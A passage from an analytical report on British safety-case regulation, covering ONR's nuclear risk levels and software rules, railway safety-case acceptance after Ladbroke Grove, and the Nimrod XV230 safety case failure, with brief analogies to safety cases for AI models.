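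HSE then let the design go on to the fourth step with some questions still open. ONR's report on closing them shows that the vendors had to answer them before safety-related construction could begin. For example, they had to demonstrate that the new backup was different from the computer systems and justify the revised reliability figures. This seems a good use of stages, because the rest of the assessment could continue while the vendors resolved the problem before construction.

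A five-year approval process is tolerable for a reactor design that may run for sixty years. But a frontier AI model is usually out of date within a year or so, so a process this slow would amount to a ban on deploying it.

### How much risk is too much

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by probabilistic safety analysis. They list the faults that could start one, estimate how often each will happen, multiply that frequency by the chance that the protective systems fail, and add up the results. ONR's inspectors compare the totals with two levels. The Basic Safety Level (BSL) separates tolerable from unacceptable risk, and risk below the Basic Safety Objective (BSO) is broadly acceptable.

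| Risk from accidents at the plant | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| An accident killing 100 or more people, per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The second row counts eventual deaths as well as immediate ones, so it includes deaths from cancers that appear years later and far away. Its lower figure is one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues used the same figure in their sketch of a safety case for AI, but as a ceiling and for events with at least 1,000 deaths.

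Neither level has legal force. An old plant that exceeds a BSL may keep running only if its owner shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term. ONR also expects a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as is reasonably practicable, and may otherwise consider shutting the plant. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which the 2026 draft is meant to replace, states that the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable (ALARP) applies at all levels of risk. The duty therefore continues below the BSO, although inspectors stop pressing for further reductions there.

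Suppose the analysis for a working reactor puts the risk of death for the most exposed person at 1 in 2 million a year, which is below the BSO. The same analysis gives a 1 in 500,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people, which is a fifth of the BSL but twenty times the BSO. The plant's risk of large accidents therefore falls between the two levels, and the company has to show that this risk is ALARP.

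An extra cooling pump with its own power supply would halve the risk of a large accident, from 2 in a million a year to 1 in a million. Over the plant's remaining 30 years, the pump would prevent 0.00003 accidents on average. If such an accident would do £100 billion of harm, counting deaths, evacuation and lost land, the expected benefit is £3 million. If the company and ONR treat a cost above ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the company would have to fit the pump at £12 million, four times the expected benefit, but could decline it at £300 million. With the pump fitted, the risk would still be ten times the BSO, and the company would have to consider the next possible improvement.

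ONR, like HSE offshore, puts good practice ahead of this sort of calculation. It has found that plants which meet good practice generally have tolerable risk figures, and often broadly acceptable ones. It uses the numbers mainly to find weak points and to decide where inspectors should spend their time.

The draft principles also restrict how a company may use averages. A plant might run at higher risk for a few weeks during a difficult repair and still have an acceptable average for the year. The company may not justify the higher risk by that average, or by the short duration alone. It must show that it can reverse the operation or otherwise recover control if something goes wrong. ONR warns inspectors to be cautious of a company that keeps extending the period because the work is late.

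Nobody can calculate a believable failure rate for some components, such as the steel vessel around a reactor core. There are too few relevant failures to count, and there is no second vessel to take over if it breaks. ONR accepts a "highest reliability" argument in such cases, but the company has to show that the vessel is as free of defects as possible and would tolerate any that remain. It also needs a comprehensive understanding of the science, and evidence for the most severe conditions in the safety case. ONR still prefers designs that do not depend on such claims.

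This is expert judgement, but the experts can draw on decades of metallurgy, established codes and experience with many other steel vessels. Inspectors had much less to draw on when they first had to judge a large piece of safety software.

### The software at Sizewell B

A reactor's protection system monitors readings such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down when they go outside set limits. Earlier British stations relied mainly on hard-wired electronics for this. According to a minister in Hansard (1989), Sizewell B was to have a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers for the "less unlikely" ones.

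This arrangement makes sense because a second shutdown system is most useful against more common faults. Suppose a fault that requires a shutdown happens once every ten years, and the primary system fails on 1 demand in 10,000. The reactor would then go unprotected once in 100,000 years on average, which is uncomfortably often. If the fault happened only once in 10,000 years, it would go unprotected once in 100 million years.

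The primary system had four parallel channels and acted when any two of them called for action. This protects well against a broken component, but not against a mistake in the program if every channel runs the same program.

Littlewood and colleagues explain that testing could not settle the matter because a small change in a program's inputs can set off a fault that every earlier test missed. By contrast, a steel beam that holds ten tonnes will almost certainly hold nine. The study group thought that engineers must assume even fairly small programs contain design faults. In the 1990s no analysis could predict that a program would meet a reliability target, and the inspectorate did not consider any numerical testing method well enough proven to be decisive.

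The inspectorate therefore used its Special Case Procedure, meant for equipment whose technology rules out the usual kind of demonstration. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992), by two of its inspectors, describes how they applied the procedure to the reactor. Nuclear Electric, the operator, had to build its case from several kinds of evidence, because no single kind would do. A minister's answer in Hansard (*Sizewell B*) lists the main kinds as excellent production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to finished product. The inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case.

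Evidence of good production covered how the software was developed. Inspectors wanted recognised standards, a quality assurance plan and a correct specification. They also wanted each design feature to be traceable to a requirement, so that they could spot anything the programmers had added beyond the requirements.

The independent assessment examined the software after it had been written. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) reported on one part of that assessment, static analysis, which examines the text of a program without running it. Engineers at Nuclear Electric also published a method for showing that the program stored in the memory chips matched the source code. Without that check, the reactor could have run a different program from the one the analysts had approved.

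There was also a limit on the reliability a safety case could claim for software, however good the evidence. Littlewood and colleagues give the limit at the time as one failure in 10,000 demands, and they advised against safety cases that needed higher reliability. They also rejected getting round the limit by combining two computer systems and multiplying their failure rates, since different teams can make related mistakes. They thought a very simple backup, possibly hard-wired, might sometimes be necessary, because only something that simple could plausibly be free of some kinds of design fault.

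This approach has much to recommend it, because it let the station use computers, which can monitor a plant in more sophisticated ways, without requiring anyone to accept a number that nobody could prove. It was also costly. The study group called recent British experience very expensive for each safety function, given the "rather modest integrity" the regulator eventually accepted.

Sizewell B has been generating electricity since 1995, but its record can't confirm that the software is as reliable as the limit allows. Even 100 genuine demands without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the software fails on less than about 3% of demands.

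### What ONR requires of software now

ONR has turned the Sizewell B approach into standing guidance. Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a company can normally claim no better than about three failures in ten demands for a computer-based system. To claim a lower failure rate, it must provide both production evidence and independent checking. Even then, the best it can claim for a single system is one failure in 10,000 demands. ONR would consider a stronger claim if software engineering improved enough to support one. A reviewer could in principle cap the credit for tests of an AI model's alignment in the same way.

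The guide recommends statistical testing, in which engineers run the system through a large random sample of realistic demands. The arithmetic is the same as for a disaster-free record. Showing with 99% confidence that the system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails on no more than 1 in a million would take about 4.6 million. The calculation works only if engineers know what demands the system will face in the plant and can reproduce them in the tests.

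The independent checkers must not work for the supplier, and where reasonably practicable they should use different methods from the supplier's. They check the final version. If they find a significant number of faults, the company must correct them, review the production process to see whether similar mistakes got in elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. ONR requires this because it treats the faults as evidence about the process that produced them. Strong evidence from either the production process or the independent checks can reduce what ONR requires of the other, but it can't make up for evidence that is unsound.

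Under the guide, ONR also limits the combined claim for computer systems that are not themselves safety systems to about 1 in 10 in any one accident sequence. This prevents a company from taking a little credit for each of several low-grade systems and multiplying the figures into a large claim.

The 2026 draft keeps the main elements under the new heading "programmable safety systems", which also covers programmable chips. It calls for good production and independent assessment, and suggests using different technologies where the company can't show that one system is reliable enough. The numerical limit is in the guide, which is due for review in December 2026.

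Two recent designs show how the guidance applies in practice. In the UK HPR1000 assessment, ONR reported that the vendor had found significant shortfalls in the production evidence for its main computer platform. ONR judged the vendor's programme for addressing them suitable, and the design had a secondary protection system built from hardware. Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor goes further and puts its hard-wired protection system in a higher safety class than the main protection system, whereas at Sizewell B the system without computers was the secondary one. ONR said the Rolls-Royce approach reinforced current good practice.

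### Finding enough inspectors

All this depends on specialists whom the industry also wants to hire. When the first generic assessments began, the inspectorate had fewer than 200 inspectors for the whole country and was struggling to fill specialist posts on civil service pay. A government review by Tim Stone, reporting around the turn of 2009, recommended reorganising the inspectorate and giving it more freedom over pay and recruitment. ONR began work as an agency within HSE in 2011 and became a separate public corporation in 2014.

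The regulator now employs about 700 people, not all of them inspectors, and recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates. When applications rise, fees rise to cover the work of assessing them. But the number of experienced inspectors does not grow as quickly, and a company planning a reactor needs many of the same people to write its safety case.

Faster assessment makes the shortage of inspectors worse unless the amount of work also falls. Suppose a design takes 100 inspector-years to assess. Finishing in four years requires 25 inspectors, and finishing in two requires 50. A regulator that promises to halve the time has to find the extra inspectors, do less checking, or rely on someone else's checks.

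### The 2025 Taskforce and what followed

In 2025 the government asked John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) told the prime minister that his brief was to propose radical reforms that would help the country build without compromising safety. The final report came out in November with 47 recommendations.

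The Taskforce concluded that the system had become more laborious than the risks justified. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), which carries ONR's own account, summarises the Taskforce's findings that safety cases had grown longer and more complex, regulators sometimes duplicated each other's work, and caution had become a habit. *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, lists five failures. Two concern the regulators directly: no single one was in charge, and their decisions were disproportionate. The other three are laws that put process ahead of outcomes, slow government policymaking, and weak incentives in an industry with little competition.

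Reed Smith also notes that Hinkley Point C needed protections that similar reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland did not. This is a fair reason to ask what the extra protections achieve, but it is weaker evidence that British regulation caused the high costs, because both of those reactors also finished many years late and far over budget. Slow assessment also did not stop the other three designs that ONR had cleared. Their British projects ran into financial or political problems. A long assessment still adds to a project's cost, and the prospect of one may deter some vendors from applying.

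ONR (2025) stressed the value of independent and robust assessment in its reply to the interim report, but it welcomed the final one. Mike Finnerty, its chief nuclear inspector, told S&P Global in June 2026 that there was "real urgency" for regulators to change how they work. Bishop, who has long worked on the assurance of nuclear control systems, thought the interim report made some valid points (*Nuclear regulations in transition*, 2025).

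The government accepted all 47 recommendations and published a plan in March 2026. The government expects to finish by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. The Taskforce wanted a new commission to oversee nuclear regulation. Until a law creates one, ONR acts as lead regulator for a group of six. The government has also committed to merging the defence nuclear regulator into ONR.

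Regulators have already changed parts of how they assess safety cases. LNB News' *ONR, EA and NRW streamline new reactor approvals* (2026) reports a revised Generic Design Assessment with a two-year target, stricter entry conditions and a policy of using foreign regulators' assessments. Stricter entry should keep out designs that aren't ready, and foreign assessments could save work where the other regulator asked the same questions. ONR also rewrote its guidance on safety cases in June. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), Colin Tait, a deputy director, said the aim was to make the safety case a practical tool for managing risk again. HSE had raised the same problem, which it called "paper safety", in the offshore industry twenty years earlier.

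The draft principles followed in July. ONR used AI to help write them, and they cover companies that use AI to help write a safety case. The company has to check what the AI produced and tell the reader where AI substantially influenced the content or analysis.

The draft also renames the BSO the "Regulatory Focus Level". Companies had come to treat the objective as a target. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the UK EPR, for example, cites HSE guidance that meeting the BSOs can be important support for an ALARP argument. In its consultation paper, ONR (2026) explains that the new level marks the point below which inspectors should not ask for further improvements, and is not a target for companies.

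The two accident figures in the table above stay the same, but several of the lower levels for radiation doses rise. For members of the public outside a site in normal operation, the level rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, which is a tenth of the legal limit of 1 millisievert. ONR says it considered the doses around existing sites and how accurately anyone can measure them. It is reasonable for inspectors to spend less time on doses this small. But the legal duty to reduce risk continues below the new level, where nobody will normally enforce it, and for accidents the level is only as reliable as the company's risk estimate. ONR therefore applies the rule only where the estimate is credible, so inspectors still have to examine how the company reached it.

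Progress on the wider programme has been slow. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by September 2026. Some items on how to define risk were more than 90 days overdue. ONR aims to publish the final principles in December 2026, but it intends to update its risk framework again once a government panel reports on what level of nuclear risk is tolerable.

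## Railways: who should accept the case

Offshore operators and nuclear companies need a state regulator to accept their safety cases, but Britain's train companies at first needed acceptance from the company that owned the track. This was Railtrack, which took over the tracks and signals when the government broke up British Rail, the national operator, in the mid-1990s. HSE accepted Railtrack's own safety case. The government ended the arrangement after less than seven years, following a collision that killed 31 people.

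### Two layers of acceptance

Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, a company that controlled a railway line could not open it to trains until HSE had accepted the company's safety case. A company that wanted to run trains on someone else's line also needed a safety case, which the line's controller had to accept at least 28 days before the service started. Companies already operating had two years to comply.

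HSE had to be satisfied with an operator's whole case for health and safety, while Railtrack looked only at the parts that could affect its own legal duties. Railtrack would have had little reason to consider how buffet staff handled boiling water, for example. It had to be satisfied that the operator's procedures, "when properly implemented", would allow it to meet those duties.

The narrow question also let operators leave out matters that Railtrack had no reason to consider, because a case needed only enough detail for its reviewer to reach a decision. HSE received a copy of each case that Railtrack accepted, but the copy could have the same omissions, and the regulations did not require HSE to accept the case.

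Involving Railtrack made sense because it knew the signals and junctions, decided which trains ran where, and owned property that a badly run train could wreck. It also had to make dozens of companies' procedures fit together, which no single operator could do. HSE kept some control because Railtrack's own safety case had to set out how it would scrutinise operators' cases and by what criteria. Railtrack also had to keep a record of each review.

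But Railtrack earned most of its income from the charges that operators paid to use its tracks, so refusing a case could mean turning away a customer. It also had an interest in how operators described their risks. If a signal was hard to see, the cheapest remedy for Railtrack was better driver training by the operator. An operator that blamed the signal in its safety case would be criticising the company whose acceptance it needed. An AI equivalent would be a cloud company that decides whether to accept the safety cases of developers who rent its computers.

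Only operators had a right of appeal. If Railtrack refused a case, or took unreasonably long over it, the operator could ask the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to accept it instead. Nobody could appeal if Railtrack accepted a case too easily. HSE could still use its general powers to stop a dangerous operation, but only if it noticed the danger.

### The signal at Ladbroke Grove

On the morning of 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains commuter service leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal, SN109, and ran head-on into a First Great Western express at Ladbroke Grove. Thirty-one people died, including the Thames driver, who had qualified 13 days earlier. ORR, the present rail regulator, puts the number of injured at over 350.

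Drivers had passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years. The signal shared a gantry with signals for several other lines, overhead electrical equipment interfered with the view of it, and its lights had an unusual layout. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one. He concluded that the driver had probably believed that the signal meant he could proceed, and that low sunlight on the lights had contributed to the mistake.

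First Great Western's operations and safety director had already written to Railtrack in 1998 to ask what it would do about the danger at SN109. The director followed up but got no satisfactory answer. Railtrack should have convened a signal sighting committee to examine SN109 from the driver's point of view, but did not. It had also failed to act properly on recommendations from inquiries into earlier incidents near Paddington. Cullen blamed incompetent management and the lack of any process that would have shown senior managers that nobody was convening the committees.

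The law required every safety case to show that the operator could ensure its staff were competent, pass safety information to other operators, and investigate incidents with them. These kinds of arrangement broke down here. Thames had not made sure that its new driver knew about SN109's record, and Railtrack had a warning from another operator in its files. The reviewers had accepted descriptions of the arrangements, and the words "when properly implemented" deferred the question of whether anyone followed them.

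The 1994 regulations made it an offence not to follow an accepted safety case, unless following it would have been unsafe in the circumstances and there was no time to revise it. Railtrack had to describe how it would make sure operators followed their cases, but only where its own duties were involved. HSE's railway inspectorate provided the outside check on Railtrack's own conduct.

Cullen found that this check had been weak. The inspectorate knew that trains had repeatedly passed red signals near Paddington but did not press Railtrack hard enough to deal with the problem. It also let trains use the new track layout for years without completing its own approval of the signalling. Cullen attributed these failings to a shortage of resources, a lack of vigour in pursuing problems, and too much trust in the companies.

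Railtrack's power to accept other companies' cases was therefore probably not the main cause of the crash. A tougher reviewer might have found the gaps in Thames's driver training, but signal SN109 belonged to Railtrack, and HSE had accepted Railtrack's own safety case. The conflict of interest was a good reason to change the system, but removing it would not have made Railtrack fix the signal.

### A rule about equipment

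A collision at Southall, on the same line, had raised a related problem in September 1997. A Great Western express ran past signals at 200 km/h and hit empty freight wagons crossing its path, killing seven passengers. The train had a system that warned drivers about signals and another that could stop the train automatically. Railway Gazette reports that neither was switched on. The law already required the operator to have an accepted safety case, but a reviewer could not have known from it which equipment would be working on a particular day.

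Thames's trains did not have automatic train protection, which would have stopped the train before the collision. The company had considered fitting it, but a cost-benefit study found that the benefits did not justify the cost. A safety case that followed this reasoning could be competent under ALARP. However, the study's result depended on estimates of how often a driver would pass a red signal when another train was in the way.

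In August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, the government published regulations that required a simpler automatic braking system at many signals by the start of 2004, rather than leaving train protection to each company's judgement. The braking requirement was a technology-based rule in Coglianese and Lazer's sense. Railway Gazette estimated that it would cost Railtrack and the companies that leased out trains at least £200 million.

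Regulators can use rules of this kind alongside safety cases. Once regulators know that a precaution works and that nearly everyone needs it, they gain little by letting each company argue about it separately. The safety case can then concentrate on hazards that have no standard answer.

### Moving acceptance to the regulator

Within days of Ladbroke Grove, the deputy prime minister, John Prescott, announced that he intended to remove Railtrack's main safety functions, mainly because they conflicted with its commercial interests. *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* (2000) made HSE responsible for accepting train operators' safety cases, as it already was for those of companies that controlled track. The regulations came into force on 31 December 2000, before Cullen had reported.

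Cullen's second report, on regulation and safety management, followed in September 2001. He supported keeping safety cases. He also wanted a body independent of Railtrack to set the industry's safety standards, and a separate organisation to investigate accidents. The government immediately accepted all 74 recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. An independent standards body started work in 2003 and an accident investigation branch in 2005.

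The transfer increased HSE's review work at a time when Cullen had found its railway inspectorate short of resources. There were about 25 passenger franchises, plus freight companies and others, and each operator had to submit significant changes as well as its original case. Suppose 40 operators each submit two significant revisions a year, and each revision takes an inspector 20 days to review. That comes to 1,600 days, or the full working year of about eight inspectors, leaving them no time for site inspections.

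Railtrack's staff had done much of this reading under the old arrangement. Without extra staff, HSE would have to take the time from inspection, as seems to have happened offshore, even though SN109 had needed better inspection.

An accident at Hatfield, north of London, showed the limits of the reform before it took effect. In October 2000 a rail broke under an express and four people died. Railtrack had known the rail was in poor condition but had not replaced it in time. That track came under Railtrack's own safety case, which HSE had already been reviewing since 1994.

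Britain's railways later became much safer. No passenger died in a train collision or derailment between February 2007 and August 2020. Changing who accepted the safety case may have contributed, but so did the automatic brakes, better track maintenance and the replacement of old carriages. The record can't show how much of the improvement came from the change of reviewer. ORR reports that the industry and government have closed or addressed all 200 recommendations, including 28 on train protection, from the three inquiries that followed Ladbroke Grove.

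### Certificates in place of safety cases

New regulations replaced railway safety cases in 2006. Train operators need a safety certificate instead, and companies that manage track need a safety authorisation. In the same year, responsibility for rail safety moved from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation (now the Office of Rail and Road), which already regulated the industry's finances.

ORR explains that the change was made because the government had to implement a European directive on railway safety, and that this was a good opportunity to consolidate British rules that differed in scope and application. The directive was meant to open up the railway market, which would have been difficult if each country required a different kind of document from operators. These official reasons had little to do with any failure of the safety case.

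An applicant for a certificate must describe its safety management system, which is how it organises people and procedures to control risk. ORR checks whether the system meets set criteria and suits the operation. Operators still need ORR's permission to run trains, so acceptance remains with an outside body. But what ORR accepts is now mainly the company's way of managing risk, and most individual changes go through a separate process.

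For AI, this would be like licensing a developer based on its safety procedures and then letting it handle each new model under them. That would save the reviewer a lot of work, but it would be a poor substitute for examining a model whose risks differ from those of earlier ones, because sound procedures don't show that the developer can control a hazard it has never encountered.

ORR has to decide on an application within four months of receiving all the information it needs. Because the four months don't start until the application is complete, a company that sends poor material can't use the deadline to force a decision. If ORR misses the deadline, the company doesn't get permission by default, because it still needs the certificate. The 1994 regulations set no fixed number of days for HSE and gave Railtrack a "reasonable time" to decide, after which an operator could go to the minister.

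Having one body regulate both safety and finances could create a new conflict of interest. ORR influences how much the track company can spend, so it might hesitate to demand expensive safety work that its own financial settlement would have to cover. But it can also make sure the settlement includes money for that work, and unlike Railtrack, it doesn't lose a customer when it refuses an application.

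### Three ways to show that a risk is acceptable

Significant changes to the railway go through the Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment, which the European Union introduced in 2009 and Britain kept after leaving. The company that wants to make the change, called the proposer, first decides whether the change is significant. It considers, among other things, how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether anyone could reverse it. If the change is significant, the proposer defines the system, lists the hazards, and shows for each hazard that the risk is acceptable. It can do this in three ways:

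- follow a recognised code of practice that covers the hazard
- compare the system with a similar one that has already proved acceptably safe
- estimate the risk explicitly and compare it with an acceptance criterion

Suppose an operator wants to move the job of closing train doors from guards to drivers, who would watch the platform on screens in the cab. One hazard is that the train pulls away with a passenger's arm or coat caught in a door.

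The operator could start with a code of practice. Suppose an industry standard specifies where the cameras must point, how clear the pictures must be and what the driver must check, and was written with trapped passengers in mind. If the operator shows that it complies, it needs no separate calculation for that hazard. But suppose the standard was written for fairly straight platforms, and three stations on the line have sharp curves that hide some of the doors. The standard doesn't cover the hazard at those stations, so the operator has to do more there.

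For the curved platforms, the operator might compare its system with another line that has used the same trains and cameras for ten years with a good record. The operator has to show that the other system would still win approval today and that it works in similar conditions. If the other line also has curved platforms but carries half as many passengers, the comparison is weak, because people get trapped more often when platforms are crowded, and crowds block the cameras. The operator could add platform staff at busy times to deal with the difference, or estimate the risk. A developer comparing an AI model with an earlier one would also have to account for what had changed.

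An explicit estimate might begin with 2 million departures a year across the line. If doors close on someone once in 500,000 departures, that happens four times a year. The door sensors fail to detect the obstruction 1 time in 20, and the driver then fails to see the trapped passenger on the screen 1 time in 50. Multiplying these figures gives 0.004 dangerous departures a year, or one every 250 years.

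If guards would have missed the passenger only 1 time in 100, the old arrangement would have allowed one dangerous departure every 500 years, so the change doubles this risk. The operator could restore the old level of risk with sensors that miss an obstruction 1 time in 40, but British law would still require it to consider whether it could reasonably reduce the risk further.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure for drivers, although it looks more precise than the other two arguments. If drivers miss a trapped passenger 1 time in 10, the estimate becomes one dangerous departure in 50 years. It also assumes that the sensor and the driver fail independently. A thin strap that slips past the sensor would also be hard to see on a screen, so the real risk could be much higher. Codes and comparisons avoid some of this guesswork by relying on experience, which is an advantage as long as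 the experience is relevant.

The method also sets numerical targets for failures of technical equipment. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills many people, the designer need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is as low as one in a billion per operating hour. As with the software at Sizewell B, testing alone could not demonstrate such a low rate, so engineers have to argue for it from the design, the failure rates of components and the quality of the development process.

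### The independent assessment body

The proposer of a significant change must appoint an independent assessment body. This body checks whether the proposer has identified the hazards properly, chosen suitable ways of showing that the risks are acceptable, and met the resulting safety requirements. In the example, it might visit the curved platforms, question the 1-in-50 figure or ask for a trial in which drivers look for trapped objects on the screens. It then writes a safety assessment report.

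The assessment body must be competent and have no part in designing or running the system, and an accreditation body or ORR must recognise it. It can belong to the same company as the proposer if it is sufficiently separate from the project. The proposer reads the assessment body's report and declares in writing that it has controlled the hazards. If it disagrees with the report, it must record its reasons. The assessment body does not give permission for the change. ORR oversees the process and separately authorises some projects, such as new types of train.

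This spares the regulator much detailed checking, but the proposer chooses the assessor and normally pays it. An assessor known for finding problems might lose business, although one that approves a dangerous change risks its accreditation. Outside verifiers paid by AI developers would face the same difficulty. Railway assessors can at least check a proposer's argument against codes of practice and decades of operating experience, and the regulator can compare their reports with what later happens on the line.

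## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that was signed off and wrong

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. No single incident had killed as many British service personnel since the Falklands War. About eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet.

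Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He had no statutory powers and worked in MOD offices with some MOD staff, but a writer in the London Review of Books (*Normalisation of Deviance*) had no doubts about his independence, given his conclusions and his readiness to name people he thought incompetent. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case written with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

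### How the fire started

The danger built up over twenty years. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried very hot air from the engines through the lower fuselage. In about 1979 it added an air-conditioning unit fed by the same duct, so the duct was hot throughout the flight, not only during engine starts. Permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment followed in about 1989. During refuelling, a forward tank could overflow through a valve in the fuselage. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep through joints and seals into the bay containing the hot duct.

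Haddon-Cave thought such an overflow was the most likely source of the fuel, followed by a leaking pipe coupling. If he was right about the overflow, every part of the aircraft may have been working as its designers intended. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator created after the accident, draws attention to this in its guidance, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. Testing the valve and the duct separately would have shown nothing wrong. To find the danger, someone had to ask what would happen if fuel from the valve reached the duct.

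### From first draft to sign-off

BAE Systems, which had inherited the design from the original manufacturers, began work on the safety case in April 2001 and was responsible for the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

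BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that work on them was unfinished, and 30% "unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. Many of the open hazards had only a vague note recommending further work. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

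The project team could have found this out by reading BAE's reports carefully, but did not. It had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

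The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". In November 2004, four months before the team finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been taken as a warning.

H73 was therefore on the list, but nobody had assessed it properly. The authors missed the overflow route altogether, although experience in service had already shown that fuel could escape from that valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage. They also got basic facts about the aircraft wrong, as the manual sets out:

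| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The bay had a system to detect and put out fires | It had neither | Anyone who inspected the bay |
| The duct carried hot air only while the engines were starting | Crews used it throughout the flight | Aircrew |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some was in poor condition | Maintenance crews |
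| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Anyone with the maintenance records |

The last error was enormous. If the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, one leak per million hours would mean one leak a century.

Haddon-Cave's claim that a good safety case would have saved the aircraft is plausible, because the people writing it only had to notice that a very hot duct ran close to fuel in a bay with no fire protection. They did not have to predict exactly where the fuel would come from, since keeping hot air out of the duct during flight would have removed the source of ignition however the fuel got in.

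### Why nobody stopped it

Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a record of something they already knew. But for much of that time the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF began flying it much more intensively in the late 1990s, so its earlier record was poor evidence about the aircraft as it flew in 2005.

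The MOD had also bought in the safety case without involving the people who knew the aircraft best, the aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base. Very few of them knew it existed, and the only computer with full access to it was at a BAE site. Haddon-Cave found that outside consultants routinely wrote military safety cases and sometimes padded them to justify their invoices. He called the result "paper safety", a term HSE had also used in the offshore industry. A railway inspector had similarly told Lord Cullen at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Outside help can still be necessary, since BAE understood the design better than most people in the RAF. Spending more does not make a company's staff take part. *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, from Human Factors 101, puts consultancy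 fees for the second Nimrod safety case at over £3 million.

The review process had little independence. The project team was reviewing work that it had commissioned and needed to finish, and its adviser, QinetiQ, had the team as a customer. No outside regulator had to accept the safety case before the Nimrod could keep flying, so the accident does not show an acceptance regime failing. An assessor from HSE's offshore division would probably have stopped the process after reading that 40% of the hazards were open. But the same assessor, working from the document alone, might well have believed what it said about the fire suppression system, because finding that error required looking inside the aircraft.

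Time and money mattered too. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed the work and cut corners. The MOD's logistics organisation was trying to reduce its costs by 20% in five years amid repeated reorganisations, and safety was no longer its top priority. A 1998 report had warned about the conflict between shrinking resources and an ageing aircraft. Under those pressures, finishing the document counted as progress, and raising an awkward question at the handover meeting would have meant more work and delay.

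### Does writing a safety case bias its author?

Some critics think the problem goes beyond bad practice. People writing a safety case start with the conclusion that the system is safe, which can lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of the method, in papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among the problems Leveson identifies, and finds them similar to those Haddon-Cave identified. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies.

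With the fuel couplings, for example, an engineer asked to support the claim that leaks are improbable might look for a low failure rate and stop there, while one asked how fuel could reach the duct would be more likely to check the maintenance records and find a leak every fortnight. Leveson has also suggested that a regulator who reads the first engineer's argument may start to think the same way instead of challenging it. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Critics have raised the same objection to safety cases for AI.

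Others doubt that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. Ladkin (2014) asked on a mailing list for safety engineers why the engineers who check compliance in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the same bias. A post on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reports seeing no systematic bias among safety-case assessors. These are the impressions of experienced people, and nobody on either side had measured the bias. Even if these impressions are right, the bias could be equally common under both systems.

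Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reject some objections to them, such as the claim that companies only ever write one at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They also point out that it is equally unclear whether most other safety activities work. The shortage of evidence for safety cases is therefore not a reason to replace them, but little supports them beyond modelled estimates such as HSE's for the offshore industry.

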